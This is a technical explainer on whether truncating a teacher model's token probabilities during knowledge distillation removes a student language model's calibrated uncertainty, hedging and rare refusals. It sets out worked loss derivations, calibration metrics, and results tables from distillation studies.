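# Does truncating teacher probabilities in distillation erase the student's calibrated uncertainty?

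## What distillation passes on, what truncation removes, and what calibration means

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and too expensive to run for everyone who wants it, so people end up using the student. In a language model, the output is a list of probabilities. At every point in a text, the teacher gives a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and training pushes the student towards the same numbers. In current models these lists often have more than a hundred thousand entries, nearly all of them tiny, so developers often keep only the largest few and drop the rest. This is called top-k truncation, where k is the number of entries they keep.

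Much of what truncation drops is junk, but some of it is useful, such as a "perhaps", an "I'm not sure", or the first word of a refusal that the teacher gives one time in two hundred. A student that never receives those entries might become more certain than its teacher, or more likely to answer when it should decline. It is easy to misjudge whether this happens and which kinds of caution it affects, partly because "uncertainty" can mean several things.

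### From raw scores to a training loss

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

In this invented example, a teacher model has a vocabulary of six tokens. Someone asks it who designed the old library in a small town, and it is about to produce the first word of its reply.

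| Next token | Logit | Probability | Target if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 3.0 | 0.605 | 0.731 |
| "It" | 2.0 | 0.222 | 0.269 |
| "Probably" | 1.0 | 0.082 | 0 |
| "I" (as in "I don't know") | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0 |
| "Perhaps" | 0.0 | 0.030 | 0 |
| "Sorry" | −1.0 | 0.011 | 0 |

Ordinary training on text uses one correct answer per position. If the text happens to continue with "The", the loss is −log q("The"), where q is the student's probability, and nothing in the text shows how close "Probably" came. Distillation replaces the single answer with the teacher's whole column of probabilities. These are soft labels, and the loss at that position becomes

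L = −Σ_i p_i log q_i

which is smallest when the two columns match entry by entry. One position is then enough to show the student that "I" deserves 5 percent. From ordinary text it would need something like twenty similar passages to meet that token once.

Many recipes combine the two losses. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a large controlled study led from Apple, uses λ times the distillation loss plus (1 − λ) times the ordinary cross-entropy loss. It also divides the logits by a temperature before the softmax, which flattens or sharpens the resulting probabilities. The study's students did best at a temperature of 1, which leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged.

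Truncating the example to k = 2 leaves "The" and "It" as the retained set. The other four tokens are the tail, and their total probability, 0.173, is the tail mass. Most recipes then renormalise, dividing the two remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one, which gives the last column. The target no longer includes any of the words that expressed doubt, and the probability of "The" has risen from 0.605 to 0.731. How the student treats the four removed tokens depends on how the loss handles tokens outside the retained set, which varies by recipe.

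Minimising the loss above amounts to minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i), a measure of the gap between two distributions. Reverse KL, Σ q_i log(q_i/p_i), swaps their roles. Both are zero when the distributions match, but they penalise neglected tokens differently. Suppose a student keeps the right ratio between "The" and "It" but gives each of the other four tokens a tenth of the teacher's probability. The forward KL is 0.26 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) and the reverse KL is 0.13. If the student cuts those four to a hundredth of the teacher's probability, the forward KL rises to 0.64 and the reverse KL to 0.18. In this example, the reverse KL can't exceed 0.19 even if the student drops the four tokens entirely. Forward KL averages under the teacher's probabilities, so the loss keeps growing as the student neglects those tokens further,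 whereas reverse KL averages under the student's probabilities, so tokens the student almost never produces add almost nothing.

Distillation methods also differ in whose text the two models process. In off-policy distillation, the text is fixed in advance, such as web pages or answers the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each position in it. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* (2026), a guide to the company's training library, gives the usual argument for on-policy distillation, which is that the student is trained to recover from its own mistakes instead of only imitating text it would never have produced.

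According to the same guide, truncation keeps the teacher's top k tokens under forward KL and the student's top k under reverse KL. With reverse KL, the comparison may therefore never include a token to which the student assigns almost no probability, no matter how much the teacher assigns it.

### Why developers truncate, and how hard

The full lists take an enormous amount of storage. Busbridge and colleagues calculated that a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, at four bytes each, needs about 129 kilobytes for every token of text. Two trillion tokens would need about 260 petabytes, or 130 per trillion, and they compare the total with the first ten years of data from the Large Hadron Collider. Many vocabularies are now several times larger. In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) report that the full list for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, takes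 303,872 bytes per position at two bytes an entry, while the top 256 entries take 1,536 bytes. Over a trillion tokens, that is roughly 300 petabytes compared with 1.5.

Besides taking up disk space, the teacher's probabilities must cross a network when the teacher runs on a separate server. Hugging Face estimates that a single thousand-token sample from a Qwen model produces about 150 million log-probabilities. When the teacher runs on the same chip as the student, it takes up memory. Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, cached the top 100 probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter teacher once and then trained the student without the teacher in memory. Peak memory fell from about 103 to 78 gigabytes, and the time per training step from 25.9 to 18.5 seconds. These constraints don't apply to the student's own logits, which exist only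 briefly during training. For that reason, *Let the Data Decide* (2026) truncates only the teacher's probabilities.

The number of teacher probabilities kept, k, ranges from 10 to 128 in the six studies that Khanbayov and Kurban tabulated. The three on-policy studies used 10 to 64, and the three that trained on fixed text used 100, 100 and 128. Outside that table, *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) goes down to k = 15 on reasoning traces, which is 0.01 percent of a 151,936-token vocabulary, and the sample configuration in Hugging Face's guide sets k to 1.

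Truncating to the top k tokens can only remove a token whose probability is at most 1/(k + 1), because at least k others are as probable or more so and the total cannot exceed one. That limit is about 1 percent at k = 100, about 9 percent at k = 10, and 50 percent at k = 1. The six-token example therefore exaggerates the effect of a cache of 100, which would keep "Sorry", whose probability is 1.1 percent. But the limit applies to single tokens. A behaviour that can begin in thirty different ways may be fairly common in total and still lose most of its openings, because each one is rare.

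The total probability in the tail also varies a good deal between teachers. In Khanbayov and Kurban's measurements, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has about 2.2 percent of its probability outside the top 256 tokens. Google's Gemma-3-4B has a median of 1.2 percent outside even the top 1,024, whereas two Qwen3 teachers have around 0.05 percent there. If the tail held a steady 2.2 percent at every position, about 90 percent of 100-token replies sampled from the teacher would contain at least one tail token.

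Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling the teacher's logits instead of taking the top k. The method draws 256 logits per token from a vocabulary of 262,000, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, then sets the target for all the others to zero and renormalises. Ryskulov and colleagues, citing an earlier Gemma report, describe the family's method as top-K, but the Gemma 3 report uses the word "sample". If the draws are independent, a token with a probability of one in a thousand appears in about 23 percent of these 256-draw samples. Under a top-k rule, the token's rank decides whether it is included, so if it ranks low in every similar context, it never appears in the student's targets.

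DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, avoids truncation altogether. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it distilled more than ten specialist teachers into one student, on-policy and with reverse KL over the full vocabulary. It also found storing the logits prohibitive, so it stored the teacher's last hidden state, from which the model's final layer computes the logits, and rebuilt the full list during training. By Khanbayov and Kurban's count, the hidden state for Qwen3-8B takes 8,192 bytes, about one thirty-seventh of the full list but five times as much as a top-256 cache. DeepSeek said it used the full vocabulary for steadier gradients and a more faithful copy of the teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls the lab "unusually explicit" about this choice, and lists Hugging Face's trainers among the tools that offer both top-k and full-vocabulary losses.

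Rebuilding logits requires the teacher's weights. Anyone who distils from a commercial model gets much less, and the supplier decides how much.

- OpenAI's API reference offers log-probabilities as an optional extra with output text, up to 20 tokens per position. The newest models may be an exception: the vendor EvoLink lists log-probability requests as rejected for GPT-6 Astra. That would fit OpenAI's rule for GPT-5.4, which allowed the option only with reasoning switched off, since OpenAI's model guidance gives GPT-6 Astra no such setting.
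- Google Cloud's reference describes a list of top candidate tokens at each step, and LangChain, a library that wraps such services, gives the range as 1 to 20. A user on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that a newer interface leaves the fields out.
- Anthropic's compatibility layer for OpenAI's software returns a log-probability field that is always empty, according to the Chinese edition of its documentation, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*.

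So a student of a closed model learns from at most the teacher's top 20 token probabilities at each position (k = 20). Often it learns from sampled text alone, which *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) calls hard distillation.

### Calibration and two ways to score it

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days for which she gave a 70 percent chance of rain. The same goes for a model: calibration is agreement between its confidence and how often it is right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Take a hundred invented answers:

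| Answers in group | Average confidence | Number right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.10

An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average. Because ECE uses absolute differences, it doesn't show that this model is overconfident in its top group and underconfident in its bottom one. ECE is also easy to game. The model got 74 of 100 answers right, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.74 would make its ECE zero, but that confidence would be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

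The Brier score guards against this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If all the answers in a group share the same confidence, the model in the table scores 0.199. A constant confidence of 0.74 scores slightly better, at 0.192, because the Brier score heavily penalizes wrong answers given at 95 percent confidence. If the model kept its three groups but gave their true accuracies as its confidence (0.80, 0.70 and 0.50), it would score 0.184, better than either. The Brier score therefore rewards a model both for confidence that matches its accuracy and for knowing which answers are shaky. A team comparing two students should look at the Brier score too.

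Whether a student counts as well calibrated can depend on the standard used. Busbridge and colleagues checked their students against three: the token that actually came next in the data, the teacher's most probable token, and the teacher's own confidence. Students that learned from the full teacher distribution were well calibrated against the data but underconfident against the teacher's top choice. Students that learned only from the top choice were overconfident against the data. For safety, the data is the standard that matters, because a student can perfectly match a teacher that is badly calibrated.

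### Four things that go by the name of uncertainty

The calibration results just mentioned all concern token probabilities, the numbers in the first table. These are the easiest kind of uncertainty to measure and the furthest from anything a user sees. They also mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about phrasing. The teacher could assign nearly all its probability to answers that name the same architect, yet split it between "The architect was" and "It was designed by", so the 0.605 on "The" does not mean 60 percent confidence about the architect. To measure factual uncertainty, a researcher has to add up the probabilities of every phrasing of the same answer, or force the choice into a single token, as multiple-choice tests do.

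Stated confidence and hedging appear in the text itself, in phrases such as "I'm about 80 percent sure", "probably" and "as far as I know". A stated percentage can be used directly in an ECE calculation, but someone must first assign a number to "probably". Either can differ from the model's token probabilities. A model can write "I'm certain" even when it gave two names nearly equal probability, if the answers in its training examples were usually worded that way.

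Abstention is declining to answer because the model doesn't know or because the question has no answer. It turns a degree of doubt into a yes-or-no decision, so it depends on a threshold as well as on the doubt. The decision can still be checked against whether the model would have answered correctly. Google DeepMind's team raised Gemma 3's factuality scores by adding post-training examples of hedging and of "refusals to minimize hallucinations", which are called abstentions here. The team describes the sampled 256-logit targets as part of pre-training, an earlier stage. For a model trained this way, the effect of truncated pre-training targets on hedging may matter less than what the later examples restore.

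Refusal means declining a request because it is harmful or against the rules, and it need not involve doubt. In an example from Hugging Face's guide, the smallest Gemma 4 model declined when asked how to make fire, while the 31-billion-parameter version gave a safety warning and then the instructions. After 150 steps of distillation from the larger model, the small one also explained how to build a fire. This is only one prompt, but the small model had declined out of habit, not because it was unsure how fire works. Its teacher lacked the habit, and training removed it, as intended.

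This is why a refusal rate is not a calibrated belief. Suppose a model refuses a certain request on 3 of every 100 samples. That 3 percent is how often the model refuses, not an estimate of the chance that the request is harmful, and no long run of outcomes could prove it too high or too low. Under a given policy, the right rate might well be 0 or 100 percent. The rate also changes with the sampling settings, even when the model stays the same. In the six-token example, "I" has a probability of 5 percent. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 lowers that to 0.6 percent, and a developer who always takes the most probable token will never see "I". The share of refusals also depends on every later step, because "I" may lead to "I can't help with that", "I don't know" or "I think it was".

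Damage to one of the four therefore doesn't imply damage to another. If a teacher refuses a plainly dangerous request 99 times in 100, the opening words of that refusal will normally be at the top of the list and survive almost any cut. A student can then keep refusing while its confidence about dates and names rises far above its accuracy. A teacher might also decline some borderline request once in 200 samples, while its student never does. If such requests make up one in a thousand test prompts, and the student's confidence is off by the full half a percentage point on each of them, the ECE changes by 0.000005, which is too little for any calibration benchmark to detect.

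## What the mathematics predicts for each way of truncating

Researchers use "truncation" for at least four different losses. The formulas look alike, but their optima differ even for the same teacher and the same k. One loss drives the tail to zero, and another doesn't constrain it.

One invented example illustrates all four ways of truncating. A user asks a borderline question about mixing two cleaning products, and the teacher has five possible first words for its reply: "The" (0.60), "You" (0.20), "It" (0.10), "Perhaps" (0.06) and "Sorry" (0.04). "Perhaps" begins a hedged answer, and "Sorry" begins a refusal. With k = 3, the retained set S is "The", "You" and "It", so the retained mass a is 0.90 and the tail mass m is 0.10. As before, p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. The student's tail mass is n, and z_j is the student's logit for token j.

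Full-vocabulary distillation with forward KL is the reference. The gradient of that loss with respect to a student logit is

∂L/∂z_j = q_j − p_j

Training lowers a logit when the student's probability is above the teacher's and raises it when the student's is below, so every logit keeps moving until the two probabilities are equal.

### Cutting the teacher but not the student

The simplest truncated loss drops the tail terms from the sum:

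L = −Σ_{i∈S} p_i log q_i

The student's softmax still covers the whole vocabulary. Since log q_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j), raising any logit, including one in the tail, lowers the log-probability of every other token. Differentiating gives

∂L/∂z_j = a q_j − p_j for a retained token
∂L/∂z_j = a q_j for a tail token

The second line is always positive, so training lowers a tail token's logit as long as the token has any probability left. The first line is zero when q_j = p_j / a. So at the optimum, the student's kept probabilities are the teacher's divided by the retained mass, and the tail tokens have zero probability. In the example, "The" goes to 0.667, "You" to 0.222 and "It" to 0.111, while "Perhaps" and "Sorry" go to zero.

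Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *Sparse Logit Sampling* and point out that it holds even if the developer never rescales the kept probabilities. Rescaling multiplies the whole gradient by 1/a, which doesn't change the optimum. A developer who stores the raw values 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10 is therefore still training the student towards 0.667, 0.222 and 0.111.

Training moves the student away from the teacher even if it starts as a perfect copy. Its gradients are −0.06, −0.02 and −0.01 on the retained tokens, +0.054 on "Perhaps" and +0.036 on "Sorry", so the first step makes it more confident and less likely to refuse. The gradient on a tail token shrinks as the token's probability falls. The probability of "Sorry" therefore approaches zero without reaching it, and longer training brings it closer.

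Reverse KL gives the opposite result. A student trained to minimize the sum of q_i log(q_i/p_i) over the retained tokens only would be severely underconfident. Each term is smallest at q_i = p_i/e, where e is about 2.718, so the student can lower every term by moving probability out of the retained set. In the example, its optimum is 0.221, 0.074 and 0.037 for the retained tokens, with the other 0.669 distributed in any way over the tail. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (Huang and Wei, 2026) shows that this optimum always puts at least 63 percent of the probability outside the retained set, whatever the teacher.

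A small change in the code avoids that. *ResOPD* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three versions of top-k reverse KL that people often confuse. One version treats each log-ratio as a constant when computing the gradient. It stops changing the student only when every retained token has exactly the teacher's probability, which also makes the total tail mass correct. The distribution within the tail is still arbitrary.

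### Renormalising both models

Many recipes rescale the student as well as the teacher. They divide the student's retained probabilities by 1 − n, divide the teacher's by a, and compare the two results. With forward KL the gradient is

∂L/∂z_j = q_j/(1 − n) − p_j/a for a retained token
∂L/∂z_j = 0 for a tail token

Only the ratios among the retained tokens now affect the loss. Any student that gives "The", "You" and "It" probabilities in the ratio 6:2:1 has zero loss. One such student gives them 0.40, 0.133 and 0.067 and puts 0.40 in the tail. If it splits its tail the way the teacher does, it outputs "Sorry" 16 percent of the time instead of the teacher's 4 percent. A student with a tail mass of 0.01 also has zero loss, as does one whose entire tail is "Perhaps". The full-vocabulary forward KL differs between these students. If the students with tail masses of 0.40 and 0.01 both keep the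 teacher's proportions within the tail, it is 0.23 nats for the first and 0.14 nats for the second.

The tail's total probability can change even when the gradient on its logits is zero, because each token's probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens. Huang and Wei prove for reverse KL that the gradients on the retained logits always sum to zero, and the same is true of the forward version above. Suppose a student gives "The" too much probability relative to "You" and "It". Training lowers the logit of "The" and raises the other two by the same total amount. Because "The" has most of the probability, it loses more probability than the other two gain, and the difference goes to the tail. If the student instead spreads probability too evenly over the three words, the tail shrinks.

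Under plain gradient descent, with each logit as its own free parameter, the sum of the retained logits never changes, and this determines the end point exactly. For example, two students might both start with the teacher's tail mass of 0.10, but one divides its retained probability 80/10/10 among the three words and the other 50/30/20. After training, both have the correct 6:2:1 ratio, but the first student's tail mass has risen to 0.124 and the second's has fallen to 0.083.

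In Huang and Wei's proposition for reverse KL, a small step raises tail mass exactly when the student's probabilities covary more with its own log-probabilities than with the teacher's. Both covariances are computed over the retained tokens and weighted by the student's renormalised probabilities. A student much weaker than its teacher tends to meet this condition because it often puts probability on the wrong retained tokens. The size of each step is proportional to n(1 − n), so a small tail grows slowly at first and faster later. Huang and Wei offer the proposition as motivation, not a guarantee, because it assumes a separate parameter for every logit at every position. Tail mass did grow in their on-policy runs, while Khanbayov and Kurban measured a smaller drift on fixed text.

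The argument holds only if the teacher chooses which tokens to retain. If the retained set is the student's own top k tokens, a more probable token replaces any token whose probability falls too low, so far less probability can end up outside the set.

The danger with this loss is therefore that it would not restore "Sorry" if training elsewhere had removed it, or reduce its probability if it became five times too common. The loss itself does not remove "Sorry", although the word "truncation" suggests that it would.

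### Putting the tail in one bucket

A third loss adds a single artificial token that stands for everything outside the retained set. Its teacher probability is m and its student probability is n:

L = −Σ_{i∈S} p_i log q_i − m log n

Anshumann and colleagues call the bucket a ghost token. *Learning from Distribution* (2026), a paper on speech models, presents the plain truncated-teacher loss and a version with a bucket, and adopts the bucket version. It is one of several recent papers to use the idea.

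The gradient on a retained token is q_j − p_j, exactly as in full-vocabulary distillation. On a tail token it is

∂L/∂z_j = q_j (1 − m/n)

which is zero as soon as the two totals agree. The optimum in the example is 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10 on the retained tokens and 0.10 in the tail. "The" is no longer overconfident. But the loss is the same whether the student's tail is 0.06 "Perhaps" and 0.04 "Sorry", or all "Perhaps", or (in a real vocabulary) a scattering of word fragments that express no caution at all.

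The student's final probabilities also depend on the path training takes. Suppose the student begins with 0.019 on "Perhaps" and 0.001 on "Sorry". Its tail is too small, so training raises both logits, each in proportion to the token's current probability. The logit for "Perhaps" therefore rises 19 times as fast at first. If training can adjust each logit independently and takes very small steps, the student finishes with about 0.0985 on "Perhaps" and 0.0015 on "Sorry". The loss is then zero, even though the student refuses less than a twentieth as often as the teacher.

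Huang and Wei show that, under reverse KL, the bucket loss equals the full-vocabulary loss minus n times the KL divergence between the two models' tails, each rescaled to sum to one. They call the bucket a tight approximation because n becomes small in practice. That is fair for the average loss but less reassuring about "Sorry", because when n is small, even a total mismatch within the tail adds almost nothing to the full-vocabulary loss.

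### Sampling from the teacher

The fourth approach draws tokens at random from the teacher's full distribution and uses their frequencies as the target. If token j comes up c_j times in N draws, the gradient is q_j − c_j/N. On average, c_j/N equals p_j, so the average gradient equals the full-vocabulary gradient. Anshumann and colleagues prove this for any unbiased sampling scheme. The average loss is therefore lowest when the student matches the teacher's full distribution, including the tail.

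A single target is noisy. Anshumann and colleagues use 50 draws, and 50 draws from the example teacher miss "Sorry", which has a probability of 0.04, 13 percent of the time (0.96^50) and "Perhaps" 4.5 percent of the time. When "Sorry" appears, its target is at least 0.02 and can be 0.08 or more. An opener with a probability of 0.005 would be missing from 78 percent of the targets and have at least four times its true probability in the rest. These errors cancel over many similar positions, unless a developer stores one set of draws and trains on the same text repeatedly, because then the same positions lack "Sorry" on every pass.

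The unbiasedness also depends on using the counts of how often each token was drawn. Suppose a recipe instead keeps the teacher's original probabilities for the drawn tokens, sets the others to zero and rescales. The wording of the Gemma 3 report would fit that procedure. The one-in-a-thousand token from the Gemma example, drawn in 23 percent of samples, would then have a target of about 0.001 each time it appeared. Averaged over all samples, its target would be about 0.00023, whereas using the counts would give the true value, 0.001.

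In on-policy distillation, the text the student writes is another source of random draws. Huang and Wei, and Yang and colleagues, both start from a bucket loss and add a correction, based on the teacher's probability for the sampled token, whenever that token falls in the tail. Averaged over the student's samples, the result is the full-vocabulary reverse-KL gradient. The bucket reduces noise. Without it, each rare correction has to represent the whole tail, and Yang and colleagues count 460 to 470 such spikes in a 30,000-token reasoning trace even when the retained set covers 98.4 percent of the probability.

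These corrections can't do much for a token the student has almost stopped producing. If the student gives "Sorry" 0.0004 and keeps everything else in the teacher's proportions, the full reverse-KL gradient on "Sorry" is −0.0019, while the forward-KL gradient is −0.0396, about 21 times as strong. Sampling filters make the problem worse. In their main mathematics runs, Yang and colleagues restrict the student's sampling to its 20 most probable tokens and to the smallest group covering 95 percent of the probability, and they note that such filters bias the gradient. Even if the student matched the example teacher perfectly, the 95 percent rule would keep "Perhaps" and exclude "Sorry".

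The optima of the four losses, with forward KL throughout, are:

| Token | Teacher | Teacher cut | Both renormalised | Tail bucket | Sampled, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.60 | 0.667 | 6 parts | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "You" | 0.20 | 0.222 | 2 parts | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "It" | 0.10 | 0.111 | 1 part | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "Perhaps" | 0.06 | 0 | anything | 0 to 0.10 | 0.06 |
| "Sorry" | 0.04 | 0 | anything | the rest of the 0.10 | 0.04 |

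### Adding a cross-entropy term

Suppose a recipe weights the distillation loss by λ = 0.7 and the ordinary cross-entropy term by 0.3. Assume for now that the text follows the teacher's distribution, so that 4 percent of replies in this situation begin with "Sorry".

When only the teacher is truncated and its kept probabilities are rescaled, the two terms combine into a single target, 0.7 times the truncated distribution plus 0.3 times the true one. The student's optimal probabilities are then 0.647, 0.216 and 0.108 for the retained tokens, 0.018 for "Perhaps" and 0.012 for "Sorry". Every tail token keeps 1 − λ of its true probability, so the student refuses 12 times in a thousand instead of 40.

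When both models are renormalised, the joint optimum is the teacher's full distribution for any weight on the cross-entropy term above zero. That distribution is the only one that minimises the cross-entropy term, and it also minimises the distillation term because it has the right ratios among the retained tokens. The same reasoning applies to the bucket. A smaller weight weakens the gradient on the tail, so the student approaches the optimum more slowly, but the optimum doesn't change.

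These results depend on the assumption about the text, which is generous, since a web page about cleaning products rarely opens with a refusal. If "Sorry" never follows in the training text, the student's optimal probability for it is zero under the cut-teacher loss, the renormalised loss and the bucket loss. With full-vocabulary distillation it would be 0.7 × 0.04, or 0.028. Under the renormalised loss, the optimal tail mass and its distribution among tokens come entirely from the text, and the teacher influences only the ratios among the retained tokens. A developer who distils a carefully trained assistant on ordinary web text could therefore copy its preferences among common words but none of its rare refusals.

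Anshumann and colleagues also test a simple repair, which gives the missing probability m to whichever token actually came next. If the text follows the teacher's probabilities, a tail token's average target is m times its teacher probability. For "Sorry" that is 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004, and "The" is still too high at 0.66. The repair restores less of each tail token's probability when the truncation removes less. With a tail mass of 2 percent, each tail token would get, on average, only 2 percent of its teacher probability.

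### How overconfident can the student become?

The cut-teacher loss is the one that predicts overconfidence, and its effect has a simple ceiling. Write p_1 for the teacher's highest probability. At the optimum the student's is p_1/a, so the excess is

p_1/a − p_1 = (p_1/a)(1 − a) = (p_1/a) m

The top token belongs to the retained set, so p_1 is at most a, and p_1/a is at most one. The excess is therefore at most m, the discarded mass, and equals m only when k = 1. In the example, the excess is 0.067 and m is 0.10.

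The same limit holds for all the retained tokens together. Anshumann and colleagues show that the absolute differences between the teacher's probabilities and the rescaled ones add up to 2m, because the tail loses m and the retained tokens gain m. They also show that keeping the k largest probabilities minimizes this total, the usual measure of error, among all choices of k tokens.

The limit carries over to ECE if the teacher's probabilities match the true frequencies. Dividing by a doesn't change which token ranks first, so the student's top choice is right exactly as often as the teacher's, but its confidence is too high by (p_1/a)m at each position. The student's ECE on next-token predictions is the average of that excess, which is no larger than the average tail mass.

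If a teacher's tail mass is 0.002, all of it on openers that decline the request, truncation can raise the student's ECE by at most 0.2 percentage points. That is less than the 0.7 percent ECE that Anshumann and colleagues measured for a student trained on the full distribution. Over 10,000 samples, the teacher would decline about 20 times, while a student at the optimum of the truncated loss would never decline. Truncation can therefore remove a rare behaviour completely while changing calibration too little for a benchmark to detect.

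The ceiling applies to each token separately. If the tail mass were 0.002 at every token, 18 percent of the teacher's 100-token replies would contain at least one tail token, and a student at the optimum could produce none of those replies.

A student at an optimum of the renormalised loss gives its top token a probability of (p_1/a)(1 − n), where n is the student's tail mass, so it can't exceed the same ceiling. That probability has no comparable floor. The student with a tail mass of 0.40 gives "The" a probability of only 0.40, which makes it 20 points underconfident. Finding that a truncated student is underconfident therefore doesn't show that the truncation was harmless.

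### What the retained probabilities determine

So far, each logit could vary independently. In a real model, the final layer computes each logit at a position by multiplying the same list of numbers, the hidden state, by a fixed vector for that token. Khanbayov and Kurban prove two theorems about the renormalised loss in this setting, when the teacher determines the retained set.

With k retained tokens, the loss depends only on the k − 1 independent differences between their logits. If the student's hidden state has 2,048 numbers and k = 64, the loss responds to movement in at most 63 of 2,048 directions. Movement along the others leaves the loss unchanged but generally changes the tail mass. If something shifts the student along those directions, the loss provides no gradient to move it back.

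They checked this at 256 positions in real text, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. The gradient's component in the unconstrained directions was zero to within rounding error. They also measured the share of the direction that changes tail mass fastest that lies in those unconstrained directions, and found 0.32 at k = 64, 0.17 at k = 256 and 0.0027 at k = 1,024. Most of that direction therefore lies where the loss does act, but the loss acts there to correct ratios among retained tokens, and any effect on the tail is a side effect.

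The second theorem splits the full-vocabulary gradient into the gradient of the renormalised loss and a second term, which training on the renormalised loss omits. This term depends on the two models' tail masses and on how far the average output vector of the tail tokens is from that of the retained tokens. For the student with a tail mass of 0.40, every gradient of the renormalised loss is zero, but training on the full loss would raise the logit of "The", where the gradient is −0.20, and lower the logit of "Sorry", where it is +0.12.

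Khanbayov and Kurban apply this result to a claim by Liu and colleagues that renormalising closes a loophole by redistributing leaked probability. Renormalising does close one loophole, the reverse-KL optimum in which the student shrinks every retained probability by a factor of e, but it doesn't move any probability into or out of the tail. However, Liu and colleagues combined the student's top tokens with the teacher's, so the theorems cover their method only while the retained set stays unchanged.

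A separate result, which holds whatever loss the developer uses, concerns how much of the teacher's distribution can be recovered from the stored probabilities. If the teacher's hidden state has d numbers, then k stored probabilities give k − 1 equations for d unknowns. Once k reaches d + 1, someone who also has the teacher's final layer can normally solve for the hidden state and rebuild every probability. With a smaller k, many different teacher distributions fit the same stored values. Khanbayov and Kurban restate this result from earlier work on extracting models through their outputs and test it on seven open teachers, where reconstruction was exact from k = d + 1 on. With only 256 probabilities from Qwen3-1.7B, where d is 2,048, the best reconstruction was 0.485 nats from the true distribution. In the six studies they tabulated, the threshold was about 14 to 500 times the k used.

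Passing the threshold wouldn't by itself preserve the student's calibrated uncertainty, because the cut-teacher loss sets every unstored token's target to zero at k = 4,097, as it does at k = 100. The developer has to reconstruct the missing probabilities and train on them.

The theorems and the threshold describe single positions, but training uses one set of parameters for all of them. Khanbayov and Kurban explain that the first theorem therefore doesn't carry over to training as a whole. The unconstrained directions differ from one position to the next, and after roughly 33 positions (for k = 64 and a hidden state of 2,048) every direction is constrained at one or more of them. The gradient split still applies, because it holds when summed over any number of positions. The threshold limits what a student can learn about the teacher from one stored position, but the student may still learn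 the teacher's general behaviour from many incomplete positions. For example, "Sorry" is outside the retained set for the cleaning question but near the top when someone asks for help with a poisoning. What the student learns from the poisoning request could spread to the cleaning question and preserve some refusals, or spread too far and produce more refusals than the teacher gave.

A real student may also lack the capacity to reach any of these optima. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove that a student trained to a local optimum of full forward KL has, on average, the teacher's entropy plus the remaining KL divergence. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so a student too small to match its teacher is less certain than the teacher on average. Their argument doesn't depend on where the target came from, so it should also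 hold for a rescaled top-k target wherever training reaches such an optimum. In the example, cutting the tail lowers the target's entropy from 1.16 to 0.85 nats. If every position were like this one, a student with about 0.31 nats of KL divergence remaining from the cut target would have the same entropy as the teacher, but the added entropy would come from probability on the wrong tokens.

Zucchet and Linderman also compared renormalisation with the bucket in a toy model with 64 tokens. Early in training, when the student chose which tokens to keep, renormalising left entropy roughly independent of k, while the bucket raised it more as k fell. When the teacher chose the tokens, this early pattern reversed. So two developers who both report "top-k distillation with k = 16" could see their students' uncertainty change by different amounts, depending on whose top 16 they kept and what they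 did with the rest.

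## Training runs on fixed text that vary how much of the teacher is kept

If a developer truncates the teacher's probabilities but not the student's, the student should become overconfident, by at most the probability that the developer discarded. Anshumann and colleagues at Samsung Research, who derived this prediction, also ran the most direct test of it. They trained 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens of web text, varying only the number of teacher probabilities each student learned from. Their 3-billion-parameter teacher was almost perfectly calibrated, so the students could not have inherited overconfidence from it. They also trained one student on the text alone and another on the teacher's probabilities for its full vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

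| Teacher probabilities kept | Loss (nats) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 2.81 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 2.96 | 7.7 |
| 12 | 2.87 | 4.7 |
| 25 | 2.82 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 2.80 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.77 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 2.76 | 1.5 |
| All | 2.75 | 0.7 |

As predicted, the student put too much probability on the top token. When it was trained on 25 or fewer of the teacher's probabilities, it predicted text worse than a student trained without a teacher.

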